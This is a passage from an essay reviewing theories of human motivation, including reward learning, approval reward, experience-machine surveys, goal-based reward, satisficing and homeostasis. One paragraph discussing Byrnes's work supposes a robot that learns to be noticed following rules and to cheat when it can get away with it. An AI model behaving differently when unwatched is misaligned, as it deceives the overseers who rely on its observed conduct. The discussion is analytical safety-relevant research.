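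The agent can learn from experience without applying Bayes' rule. De Font-Reaulx shows that the ordinary prediction-error method, with the signal in place of reward, also finds the right values in simple settings if the signal is correct on average. If a snack has a basic value of 2 and the signal is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the errors cancel out and the estimate settles around 2.

The method fails when the signal is wrong in the same direction every time. In De Font-Reaulx's example, an agent's basic value depends on healthy eating, but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of −2 and always produces a signal of 5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and about 4.4, and approaches 5 as the agent eats more doughnuts.

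She could still correct the mistake by reasoning, just as someone who reads the calorie count wants the doughnut less. But her reasoning would need evidence from another source. Someone who doubts her eyes can touch the object, and someone who doubts her taste for sugar can notice how she feels an hour later or listen to a doctor. If all these sources were wrong in the same way, she would have no way to discover the mistake.

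Addiction is harder to explain, because many addicts know that the drug produces a signal out of proportion to any good it does them, yet they keep taking it. The comparison with optical illusions partly explains this, since knowing where a craving comes from may not remove it, just as knowing that two lines are the same length doesn't make them look the same. But someone who has measured the lines doesn't keep acting as though one were longer. De Font-Reaulx's conclusion is about rational agents, so addiction doesn't refute it, but it does limit how much of human behaviour the conclusion describes.

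It also isn't clear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx denies that his theory requires any real goodness in the world. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and says that we could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. Kurt would refuse a pill that merely made him feel holy, because he believes that feeling holy is different from being holy. But such a belief isn't enough to support the claim that sugar misleads people, because a signal can be misleading only if there is a fact that it misrepresents. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether there is such a fact.

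Evidentialism also differs from Turner's view on whether people maximise anything. Turner's diner wants many separate things that became important to her at different times. De Font-Reaulx holds that every human motive aims at the same quantity, and that over a lifetime people change only their expectations about what will provide it.

### The reward of being approved of

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares the worry that powerful artificial agents will be ruthless, treating people as obstacles or tools. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he asks why most people aren't like that. He finds the existing answers unsatisfying, including the theory of human values that Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope developed from the idea that reward shapes thoughts.

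Byrnes believes that the brain has an innate reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things count for or against. He calls one component *approval reward*. When a man and his friend Zoe are paying attention to each other, he finds her good mood rewarding and her bad mood punishing, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. His brain produces similar signals when he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day and explains why people follow rules when nobody is watching and feel proud of doing so.

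Rewarding good behaviour from outside would have a different effect. Suppose a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices the robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be noticed following the rules, and to cheat when it can get away with it. Approval reward, by contrast, responds to a person's thoughts as well as his visible behaviour. If someone considers cheating Zoe, he pictures her disgust and feels worse at once, even though she can't read his mind.

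Byrnes uses the same idea to explain long-term plans. Byrnes thinks that someone saving for three months to buy a car is mostly enjoying herself already, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends how it is going, even though she seems to be suffering now for a later reward. On Byrnes's account, an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in fifteen years takes a chemistry class because people she admires would approve of it today. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward can have taught her what it is like, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward fifteen years away counts for practically nothing.

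Approval also explains why people can want something without wanting to want it. One part of the reward function makes a man on a diet crave sweets, and another makes him wish he didn't, because the people he admires value restraint. But Byrnes expects a ruthless maximiser to want to keep its desires, since keeping them is usually the best way to satisfy them.

This theory keeps reward central to human motivation. In Byrnes's view, people are kind because their reward function contains something that those of present-day artificial agents lack. People may still aim at the approval itself rather than the signal it produces, which would make his theory compatible with Turner's main claim. Byrnes and Turner disagree about how much depends on innate reward. If Turner is right, a person can come to care about friends because she was thinking about them when the pizza arrived. Byrnes would expect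 a person whose only rewards were things like pizza to treat her friends as a way of getting them.

The evidence for approval reward is thin so far. Byrnes traces it to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but their existence is a hypothesis. Imagined approval can also explain almost any behaviour, since even someone who rebels against the people around them may be seeking the imagined approval of a dead poet. Sociopaths offer a more independent check, because Byrnes thinks that they may lack approval reward and that they come closer to ruthless planning in some ways. He also mentions people who take well-paid jobs to give the money away. Outsiders used to assume that these people wanted status, and he believes the practice became more common once a community formed that admired it. That fits his theory, but the community also spread the idea and the arguments for it, which could explain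 the growth too.

### Would people take the reward without its cause?

Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. This is awkward for his view because, as he admits, people who simply steered towards having eaten pizza would not choose that way. If pleasure counts as reward, people who would take the pleasure alone also pass his test for a reward optimiser, at least for pizza. But pizza may be an unfair example, since people eat it largely for the taste. Friendship and achievement are harder cases, and philosophers have been asking about them for fifty years.

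Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined stimulating a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. He asked whether she should plug in for life. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to stay behind to help them, and in his 1989 version he added that she would forget having plugged in. He expected nearly everyone to refuse. Philosophers have mainly used the case against the theory that only pleasure makes a life go well, but it also bears on what people want.

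In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and whether they wanted to leave. He told some that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were rich artists in Monaco. He concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation and adds that people may also dislike the risk.

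In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias altogether by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy. Weijers (2018) used a survey in *Experience Machine Experiments* to test how much the answers depend on family and friends.

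| Survey | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original question | 16% of 79 |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; reality is a prison | 87% of about 24 |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; reality is wealth in Monaco | 50% of about 24 |
| Weijers | Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 54.5% of 82 |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% of 81 |
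| Weijers | A tidier version of Nozick's question | 42% of 140 |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends in machines of their own | 68% of 101 |

Status quo bias can't explain all of this. If De Brigard's students had only wanted to stay where they were, they would have answered the same way whether prison or a life in Monaco awaited them outside the machine. *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent chose reality when the question was reversed, but that figure comes from the prison version, where anyone who dislikes prison has a reason to stay in the machine. The Monaco result is better evidence of bias, although leaving the machine would still have meant losing everyone the students had known.

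Weijers's comparisons give a rough idea of the size of status quo bias. Tidying up Nozick's question raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change removes the status quo directly, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken respondents' attachment to their present lives.

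Hardly anyone in Rowland's survey chose the machine when the two lives were equally pleasant. The encyclopedia article criticises him for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that even someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter has a reason to choose it if they lose no pleasure by doing so. The survey therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. In Weijers's version, where the machine was far more enjoyable, about half were willing to give reality up.

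Together these answers suggest that people want both pleasure and its normal causes, and will trade one for enough of the other. If so, they care about pleasure more than Turner's word "weakly" suggests, but they don't have the reliable preference for reward that he requires of a reward optimiser. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found something similar in 2018: when they replaced the machine with a pill, support for the pleasant option rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The encyclopedia article notes that such a pill changes how people feel without replacing the world around them, so those who took it could keep their friends.

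All these surveys have weaknesses as evidence about motivation. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for someone, and respondents might not choose that for themselves. Many people also ignored the instructions. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Professional philosophers are not immune to such biases either, according to *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. A person who refuses the machine may also be avoiding the distress she feels at the thought of it, in which case a feeling still guides her choice.

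The effect of family and friends in Weijers's later survey is large, but each theory can explain it. Turner could say that many people refused the machine because they wanted their actual friends, and had less reason to refuse it once those friends were gone. Byrnes could say that nobody was left to disapprove. Someone who thinks people maximise reward could say that a lonely reality is less pleasant, which makes the machine more attractive. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would have to keep the two lives equally pleasant while varying whether the friends are there and what they think of the machine.

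## The view that goals create their own reward

Turner, de Font-Reaulx and Byrnes all assume that the brain produces some kind of reward before a person has decided what to pursue. Other researchers think that people adopt a goal first, and that reaching it is rewarding because it is their goal. For example, a woman who has set out to finish a crossword enjoys filling in the last square, but she wouldn't enjoy watching a stranger do it.

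### The reward paradox

A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives its reward as a number, separately from the picture on the screen, and a programmer has decided in advance what earns points. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals have no obvious separate channel for reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations like any others, and nothing outside the animal attaches a number to them, so the animal has to work out how good they are. The standard theory describes how animals learn from reward but not where the reward comes from, a gap that Juechems and Summerfield call the *reward paradox*.

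Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution may have built the conversion from sensation to reward into the brain for basic needs such as hunger. But they doubt that fixed wiring can explain why a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. A defender of innate reward could reply that the vegetarian expects to feel guilty and that guilt is an innate punishment. It is harder to find an innate reward for climbing a mountain or solving a puzzle, where the only apparent benefit is having done it. People even persist with tasks they know will leave them worse off, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy.

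Juechems and Summerfield propose that a person represents both her present state and the state she wants to reach. Reward is the amount by which an action shrinks the distance, d, between them:

reward = d(before) − d(after)

On this view, reward is the amount by which a person gets closer to a goal. If a man decides to swim 40 lengths of a pool, each length brings a reward of 1, for a total of 40. A man who swims the same distance with no target gets no reward of this kind. The formula comes from older theories of how the body regulates things like its water level. Juechems and Summerfield extend these theories to aims such as professional status.

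Juechems and Summerfield also think the theory explains how people make large decisions. A school student who planned in the model-based way would have to search through an enormous number of possible futures to find the most rewarding career. They suggest that she instead picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and works backwards from it to law school, good exam results and fewer evenings with friends. This requires much less computation and sounds more like real life. But it doesn't explain why she picked law rather than medicine, which is the hardest part of the decision. They also accept that people sometimes do things simply because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full.

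### Meaningless pictures as rewards

If goals create their own reward, something that has never benefited anyone should become rewarding as soon as someone adopts it as a goal. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (*Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, 2021) tested this by scanning people's brains while they learned by trial and error. A good choice sometimes earned points and sometimes produced an abstract pattern that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal. The patterns kept changing, so none could slowly acquire value as the sound did for the mouse waiting for cheese.

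McDougle and colleagues found that people could learn from the patterns, and that the patterns produced reliable reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine. Those signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep instructions in mind, had been more active while they took in the goal. The match with ordinary reward was incomplete, because the prediction errors for patterns did not reach statistical significance in one part of the striatum. The evidence about dopamine is also indirect, because brain scans measure blood flow.

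Goals may also account for some of the evidence for a common currency in the brain. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, noticed that earlier experiments on choice had asked people to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option was always the one that best fitted the task. They therefore asked people to pick the best option on some occasions and the worst on others. Both choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fitted the current task. Activity that earlier researchers had interpreted as value may therefore have reflected how close people were to doing what the experimenter had asked. But they also found separate signals of expected reward, so the brain still tracks how good the options are when people have a goal.

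### How well people learn from an invented reward

People in McDougle's experiment learned less well from patterns than from points. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, ran two online experiments with students to find out why.

In each block of trials, a student had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, of vegetables for example. Each picture appeared 13 or 14 times, and guessing would be right a third of the time. In three of the blocks, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In the other three, every trial began with two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". The right key then produced the goal pattern without its label, so the student had to remember which pattern was the goal. Students also pressed a separate key to "collect" each point or goal pattern,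 which let the researchers check whether they had recognised it.

The first experiment used new patterns on every trial, while the second used the same two throughout.

| | New patterns on every trial | Same two patterns throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 90 | 93 |
| Accuracy with points | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy with goal patterns | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| How rewarding points felt, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 3.60 |
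| How rewarding goal patterns felt, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.41 |

The students learned from the patterns, but points worked better in both experiments. The degrees of freedom in the first experiment's tests correspond to 82 students rather than 90, but eight students are too few to explain a gap of 14 percentage points.

Molinaro and Collins tested three explanations for why students learned less from goal patterns than from points. One is that students may sometimes have forgotten which pattern was the goal. In the first experiment, they collected goal patterns slightly less accurately than points. In the second, they did not, yet they still learned less from the patterns. Students who had more trouble collecting patterns than points also did not show a larger gap in learning. The researchers conclude that such lapses played a marginal role. This conclusion applies to attentive students,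 because the researchers had already excluded anyone who made many mistakes in collecting.

Another possibility is that remembering the goal took up *working memory*, which holds the few things a person is currently thinking about, and left less of it for learning the keys. This explains why the gap shrank from 14 points to 3 when the patterns stayed the same. Students who did well on a separate memory test also learned faster. But scores on that test did not predict how much slower students learned from changing patterns than from points, so memory is probably not the whole explanation.

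The patterns may also have been weaker rewards than points, which would affect the estimates differently from slower learning. Suppose a point is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, as in the mouse example, so the estimated value of the right key approaches 1. If a pattern is worth only 0.71, the estimate rises to about 0.36, then 0.53, and approaches 0.71. If the pattern is worth 1 but the learning rate drops to 0.4, the estimate rises to 0.4, then 0.64, and still approaches 1.

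In the first experiment, a model with different learning rates for points and patterns fitted best, and a model with weaker rewards for patterns fitted almost as well. In the second experiment, the model with weaker rewards fitted best. The average estimated value of a pattern was 0.94 of a point, although some students seemed to value patterns more than points. Students with lower estimates showed a larger gap in learning, but this adds little evidence because the researchers had calculated the estimates from the same choices. In their own ratings, which are more independent evidence, students also found patterns less rewarding than points, but only by about 0.2 on a five-point scale.

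In the second experiment, the students had no preference between the two patterns before they learned which would be the goal. By the end, they liked the goal pattern 0.65 points more than the other, as the theory predicts. But by then the goal pattern had accompanied success in three blocks of trials, so ordinary conditioning, of the kind that makes a mouse value a sound, could have produced the same preference.

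### The cost of inventing a reward

In a follow-up paper, *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) proposed that people make a new goal easier to use by compressing, or simplifying, its reward function, which in these tasks only has to separate successes from failures. At first, a student has to hold the details of a goal pattern in working memory and compare each outcome with it. After some practice, she may notice that every goal pattern is purple. She can then store "purple is good" in long-term memory and use working memory to learn which keys to press.

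In one experiment, each block contained one to four pairs of goal and nongoal patterns. Each trial began with a reminder of the goal, so the 54 students never had to remember more than one pair at a time. Yet they learned the keys less well when the block contained more pairs, and even with a single pair they did worse than with points. The students seem to have tried to keep track of all the goals in a block, although they may just have confused the patterns with one another.

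A second experiment, with 51 students, tested the role of simplicity more directly. The outcomes were eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In others students had to consider all three features, as when the goals were a filled orange cross, a filled green circle, an empty green circle and an empty orange circle. Each figure appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but students learned the keys better and recognised the goals more accurately when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins argue that the better recognition doesn't explain the better learning, because the students whose recognition improved most were not reliably those whose learning improved most.

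The time students took to collect a goal figure fell from 422 milliseconds in the early blocks to 316 in later blocks that reused the figures. It fell more sharply when the rule was simple. In both experiments, students who collected faster in one condition than another also tended to learn better in that condition. This fits the idea that a simple rule frees working memory for learning. But Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could instead cause faster collecting, because a student who already knows the right key expects to see a goal and is ready to collect it.

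Two further experiments suggest that repetition alone does not make a goal easy to use. Showing goal patterns more often did not improve learning when there were too many patterns to hold in mind. Learning got worse when the same pattern was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others, which suggests that people can store a rule only if it stays the same.

People can therefore invent a reward in a few seconds, but using it takes mental effort they also need for working out how to get it. This gives them a reason to prefer goals they can recognise by a simple rule. Molinaro and Collins connect this with what philosophers call *value capture*, in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it stood for. For example, someone might start walking for her health and end up walking for the number on her step counter. But a goal that is simple to recognise can still be hard to reach, such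 as finishing a marathon in under three hours.

### Rewards or information?

These experiments support the theory less strongly if the students treated the patterns only as information about which key was right. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025) give some reason to think people can learn this way. They told 90 people to aim for "+1" in some blocks and "+0" in others. People averaged 83 per cent correct when aiming for +1 and 77 per cent when aiming for +0, so they could treat a symbol of failure as success with only a modest drop in accuracy.

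But the model that best described their choices contained no reward learning. It combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthened whichever key a person had pressed, right or wrong. Someone who remembers that a key produced the required symbol can press it again without having found the symbol rewarding. This explanation fits McDougle's scans less well, because the patterns produced signals in the same circuits as points did.

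Even if reaching the goal was rewarding, this may have been only because it led to something people already found rewarding. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, warns that people who follow an experimenter's instructions may not value the result for itself. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or win the experimenter's admiration. Byrnes could then say that the goal pattern works through approval. An experimenter could test this by announcing halfway through that the remaining answers would be deleted unread, then checking whether people still tried to get the goal pattern. A better test would use goals that people had chosen for themselves, which Molinaro and Collins say researchers still need to study.

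### Where the goals come from

One of De Font-Reaulx's two objections to the goal-based view is that it leads to a regress. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody is born wanting to prove it, so a mathematician who wants a proof for its own sake must have acquired that goal, presumably by learning. But learning needs some measure of success, and on the goal-based view the learner's goals supply that measure. She would therefore have needed an earlier goal to learn the new one, and she must have acquired that earlier goal somehow too.

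Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that this view is circular, because if people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, neither explains the other. They suggest that simple needs might lead to more complex goals, as when a hungry person needs money, then a job, then a law degree. Hunger is innate, so no earlier goal is needed to explain it, but this accounts only for people who want a law degree as a means to something else. Juechems and Summerfield also mention the influence of friends and advertising, and suspect that people choose goals partly arbitrarily. An arbitrary choice wouldn't need an earlier goal either, but it would make it hard to explain why people often choose ambitions that suit their talents. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals.

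Rigoli offers a better reply, using an experiment on rats that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. The rats learned that a signal came before sugar water, and the experimenters then used a drug to put them off sugar water, as Adams and Dickinson had done with pellets. The rats were then given a lever that produced the signal but no sugar water. If they had cared about the signal only as a way to get sugar water, they should have ignored the lever, but they pressed it. Habit may explain why Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing, but on Rigoli's description these rats first met the lever after they had been put off sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become an end in itself.

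If he is right, a creature can acquire a new end without already having a goal to do so. The process starts with an innate reward such as food, and the new end can survive after that reward has lost its appeal. Rigoli argues that people also acquire ends by imitation. For example, a girl might realise that her older sister wants to climb a certain mountain and begin to want to climb it herself, before climbing has brought her any reward.

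The first part of this reply gives up the idea that goals come before reward, because the rats acquired their new goal through an innate reward they had not chosen. A defender can still say that a goal, once someone has it, creates its own rewards. But the account of where goals come from is then close to Turner's, in which reward trains people to want things other than reward. Goals acquired by imitation are more independent of reward, although someone who thinks people maximise reward could say the girl copies her sister because being like her is rewarding.

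### Proofs and calories

De Font-Reaulx's other objection is that reflective goals work very differently from simple rewards such as calories. Food provides a signal within seconds, several times a day, and a baby can respond to it without knowing what food is. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would take years, come at most once, and mean nothing to someone who didn't understand it. If achieving the goal were the only reward, a mathematician might work on the proof until her death without receiving any reward to learn from.

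Juechems and Summerfield's formula provides part of an answer, because it rewards progress as well as success. A mathematician who proves a useful intermediate result is closer to her goal, like the swimmer after each length. But the swimmer knows how far he has to go, whereas the mathematician may spend a year on an approach that seems to bring her closer and turns out to be a dead end. At best, the formula can reward her for the progress she estimates she has made.

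Compression also narrows the difference, since people can learn to recognise a simple goal almost automatically. But the students in those experiments were looking for a colour or a shape that appeared within seconds of a key press. McDougle's experiment shows that reward circuits can respond to an arbitrary picture, but not that they respond to something as abstract as justice or mathematical truth. A defender could accept that people have two kinds of reward, one innate and one that depends on their goals, but would then have to explain how a hungry mathematician decides between lunch and another hour on the proof. De Font-Reaulx's own solution is that both lunch and the proof matter to the mathematician as evidence of basic value.

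### Why not set trivial goals?

A person who pursues a goal she has adopted can look like an optimiser, because the goal provides a fixed standard for judging her actions. But if she also chooses her goals, she partly chooses what will count as reward. We can then predict little about what she will do from the claim that she maximises reward, unless we can also explain how she chooses her goals.

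O'Reilly and colleagues (2014) propose in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that people value things differently before and after committing to a goal. While choosing, they carefully weigh the benefits and drawbacks of possible goals. Once they have chosen, they mainly value progress towards the goal. This could explain why someone who hesitated for months before starting a degree then works obsessively to finish it. But people might also count the reward of reaching a goal among its benefits when they choose, and then the easiest goals would often look best.

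The swimmer could set himself a goal of 2 lengths instead of 40. If he measures his progress in lengths, he earns a reward of only 2, but he can set the same goal again as soon as he reaches it. If he measures it as a share of the goal, either goal earns a total reward of 1, and the shorter one takes a twentieth of the time. He could do better still by repeatedly deciding to touch the side of the pool, which is within reach. If he chooses his goals only for the reward of reaching them, it is hard to see why he would ever swim 40 lengths.

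## The view that human motivation maximises nothing

The swimmer may never have compared 40 lengths with 2. Perhaps he chose 40 because a friend swims 40, kept going because he had decided to, and stopped when he got there. If so, he wasn't trying to maximise anything. On the view that human motivation maximises nothing, much of life is like this. People take what is good enough, keep their needs within bounds, and carry on with goals they wouldn't choose if they were starting again.

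### Taking the first good offer

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people rarely have the information or the computing power to find the best option. Instead, they have an *aspiration level*, a standard that an option must meet, and they take the first option that meets it. He later called this *satisficing*. For example, a man selling his house might decide on an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. His aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't.

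A defender of maximisation can reply that stopping early may be the best policy once we count the cost of searching. Suppose every offer for the house is equally likely to fall anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for another one costs £2,000. If the seller has an offer of r thousand pounds, the average improvement from one more is (300 − r)²/200 thousand pounds. This equals the cost of waiting when r is 280. A seller who wants as much money as possible should therefore take the first offer above £280,000, which is what a satisficer with that aspiration level would do.

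If the cost of waiting fell to £500, the maximiser would immediately raise his threshold to £290,000, while the satisficer would stay at £280,000 until a run of good offers led him to expect more. The maximiser also needs to know the range of likely offers, which is the kind of information Simon thought people lacked. He could try to work out how much research is worth doing, but that calculation takes effort too. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018) describes the same regress in theories where people calculate whether planning is worth the effort. Its solution is that people learn from experience when planning tends to be worthwhile, which makes them more like the satisficer.

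### Set points

Someone who is cold wants to be warmer, but only up to a point. The body has a *set point* for temperature, a level it keeps close to by warming itself when too cold and cooling itself when too hot. It regulates water and blood sugar in a similar way. This looks like the opposite of maximising, since a person at the right temperature wants no more heat.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argue that the two descriptions are equivalent. They define *drive*, D, as the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

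D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of one bodily variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and the sum covers all the variables. The numbers m and n determine how strongly large deviations count and how needs affect each other. Reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Juechems and Summerfield's formula for progress towards a goal has the same form. Suppose a woman's temperature is 35°C, her set point is 37°C, and m and n are both 1. A bath that warms her by 1.5 degrees reduces her drive from 2 to 0.5, so its reward is 1.5. If the bath warmed her by 5 degrees instead, she would reach 40°C and her drive would rise to 3, so its reward would be −1.

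Now let D₀ be her drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on her drive at later steps. The first reward is D₀ − D₁, the second is D₁ − D₂, and the discounted sum comes to:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

She can't change D₀, because it describes where she starts. She can increase the left-hand side only by reducing the sum in brackets, which is her total discounted deviation from her set points. So whatever plan brings her the most reward also keeps her closest to those set points.

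The equivalence requires γ to be less than 1. Without discounting, the rewards along the way cancel out, so only the first and last states matter. Suppose one animal reduces its thirst from 4 to 0 at once, while another lets it rise to 9 before drinking until it reaches 0. Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 4, although the second may nearly have died. If γ is 0.9, the first still earns 4, but the second earns −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

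The theory explains some behaviour that a simple thermostat would not produce. In one experiment, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learn to do the same, because warming up before the alcohol arrives reduces the total deviation from normal temperature.

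It also explains how needs compete. If n is 3 and m is 2, a drink that reduces thirst from 2 to 1 gives an animal with no other needs a reward of about 1.8. If the animal also has a hunger of 3, the same drink gives a reward of only about 0.6. Keramati and Gutkin point to evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on the animal's need for salt as well as on the taste.

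### What the equivalence shows

Keramati and Gutkin have a good answer, for bodily needs, to the objection that reward is simply whatever animals seek, because researchers can measure temperature and blood sugar without watching what an animal chooses. An animal whose behaviour keeps these variables as close to their set points as its surroundings allow is an optimiser, so holding set points is not evidence against maximisation.

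But the definition of reward guarantees that the best plan for collecting this reward is also the best plan for staying stable. This equivalence would hold even if no animal had ever maximised anything, so it isn't evidence that real animals follow that plan or come close to it.

The total reward can also never exceed D₀. A woman who is already warm, fed and rested has a D₀ of zero, so the best she can do is avoid a loss. The pebble collector that Silver and colleagues imagined also maximises a sum, but always has more to gain. People who think that human motivation maximises nothing are often impressed by how readily people stop when they have had enough, which fits the theory.

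The equivalence can also fail if the brain misjudges what an outcome will do for the body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate this from taste and smell, since digestion is too slow to teach them much. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they had drunk enough. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. Conversely, animals will work for saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no calories, and so pursue a sign of recovery at the expense of actually recovering.

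Set points are much harder to find for most of what people care about. Nobody knows how many friends or how much professional success would bring a person's drive to zero. If people choose their own set points, as Juechems and Summerfield suggest they do with careers, then the quantity they maximise depends on their choices.

### Goals that people keep

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) point out that people stick even to goals in which they have invested nothing, so the usual explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, that people hate to write off what they have invested, must be incomplete. In a 2022 experiment, the psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked adults and children to choose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before choosing, and others only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards had a strong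 tendency to keep the goal they had chosen, even though they hadn't started on either.

In another experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, people worked towards a goal step by step while watching its value and the values of the alternatives change. Sometimes they would have done better to switch. But as they got closer to their goal, they increasingly ignored the alternatives, though they still noticed when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were also worse at reporting what the alternatives had looked like. People responded more to a fall in their own goal's value than to an equal rise in an alternative's. A maximiser would treat the two as equally good reasons to switch, because both change the difference in value by the same amount.

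Holton and colleagues argue that such stubbornness is often useful. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can spend the day thinking about where to buy the ingredients rather than reconsidering the menu. She may also walk past the takeaway without noticing it, just as Ainslie's runner might get past the party if he could stop comparing it with the race. A definite goal can also stand in for benefits that are too vague to guide action from moment to moment. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, someone takes up a sport for the company and the exercise, but mainly wants to win once the game starts. He may keep trying to win after the game has stopped being good for him or his friendships.

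The main difficulty for theories of this kind is explaining how people give up goals. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare their progress with a stored standard, such as the rate of progress they expected, instead of continually comparing their goal with all the others. That is close to satisficing, since a person would give up a goal when progress falls below the standard, rather than when something better comes along. Animals seem to use a similar rule to decide when to leave a patch of food. But comparing the present patch with the average can be the best way to collect food over a whole day, so using the rule doesn't show that an animal isn't maximising.

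A trait can be useful to someone who isn't pursuing its benefits, as blinking protects the eyes of people who have never thought about dust. Stubbornness may work the same way. A defender of maximisation can agree that stubbornness is useful, and say that people maximise over a lifetime once we count the effort of thinking. But if stubbornness works like blinking, the person in the experiment is just not looking at the alternatives, rather than calculating what is best for her whole life.

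### Choosing goals by habit

People also have to choose their goals, and comparing all the possible ones would take far too long. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people choose goals by habit and then plan how to reach them. For example, a journalist may seek interviews every day because this has usually been worthwhile. But she has to plan each interview separately, since reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident.

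To test this, they had people choose between two options at a time, from a set of four. Options 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and options 2 and 4 to a red one. Every option also had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

Suppose someone chooses option 1, lands in the green state by chance and receives a reward there. A good planner would have no reason to change her next choice, because all the options are equally likely to lead to green. Someone acting from simple habit would become more likely to choose option 1 again, but not option 3, which she hadn't chosen. Cushman and Morris found that the reward also affected people's choice of option 3, the other option that led to blue. The reward had apparently strengthened the goal of reaching blue, even though they hadn't reached it that time.

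People in this experiment therefore planned efficiently towards a goal they had no good reason to prefer. This is evidence against the idea that people choose their goals by working out which will bring the most reward, but not against the idea that reward trains them. The habit exists because of past rewards, and in the journalist's case it usually leads to a sensible goal. Turner and a supporter of Simon could both accept this, although the experiment does not show whether people stop looking once a goal is good enough.

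Some researchers doubt that ordinary reward learning explains habits like these, and suggest that people instead plan with ready-made sequences of actions. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations, which produced evidence for both.

### The pencil on the wall

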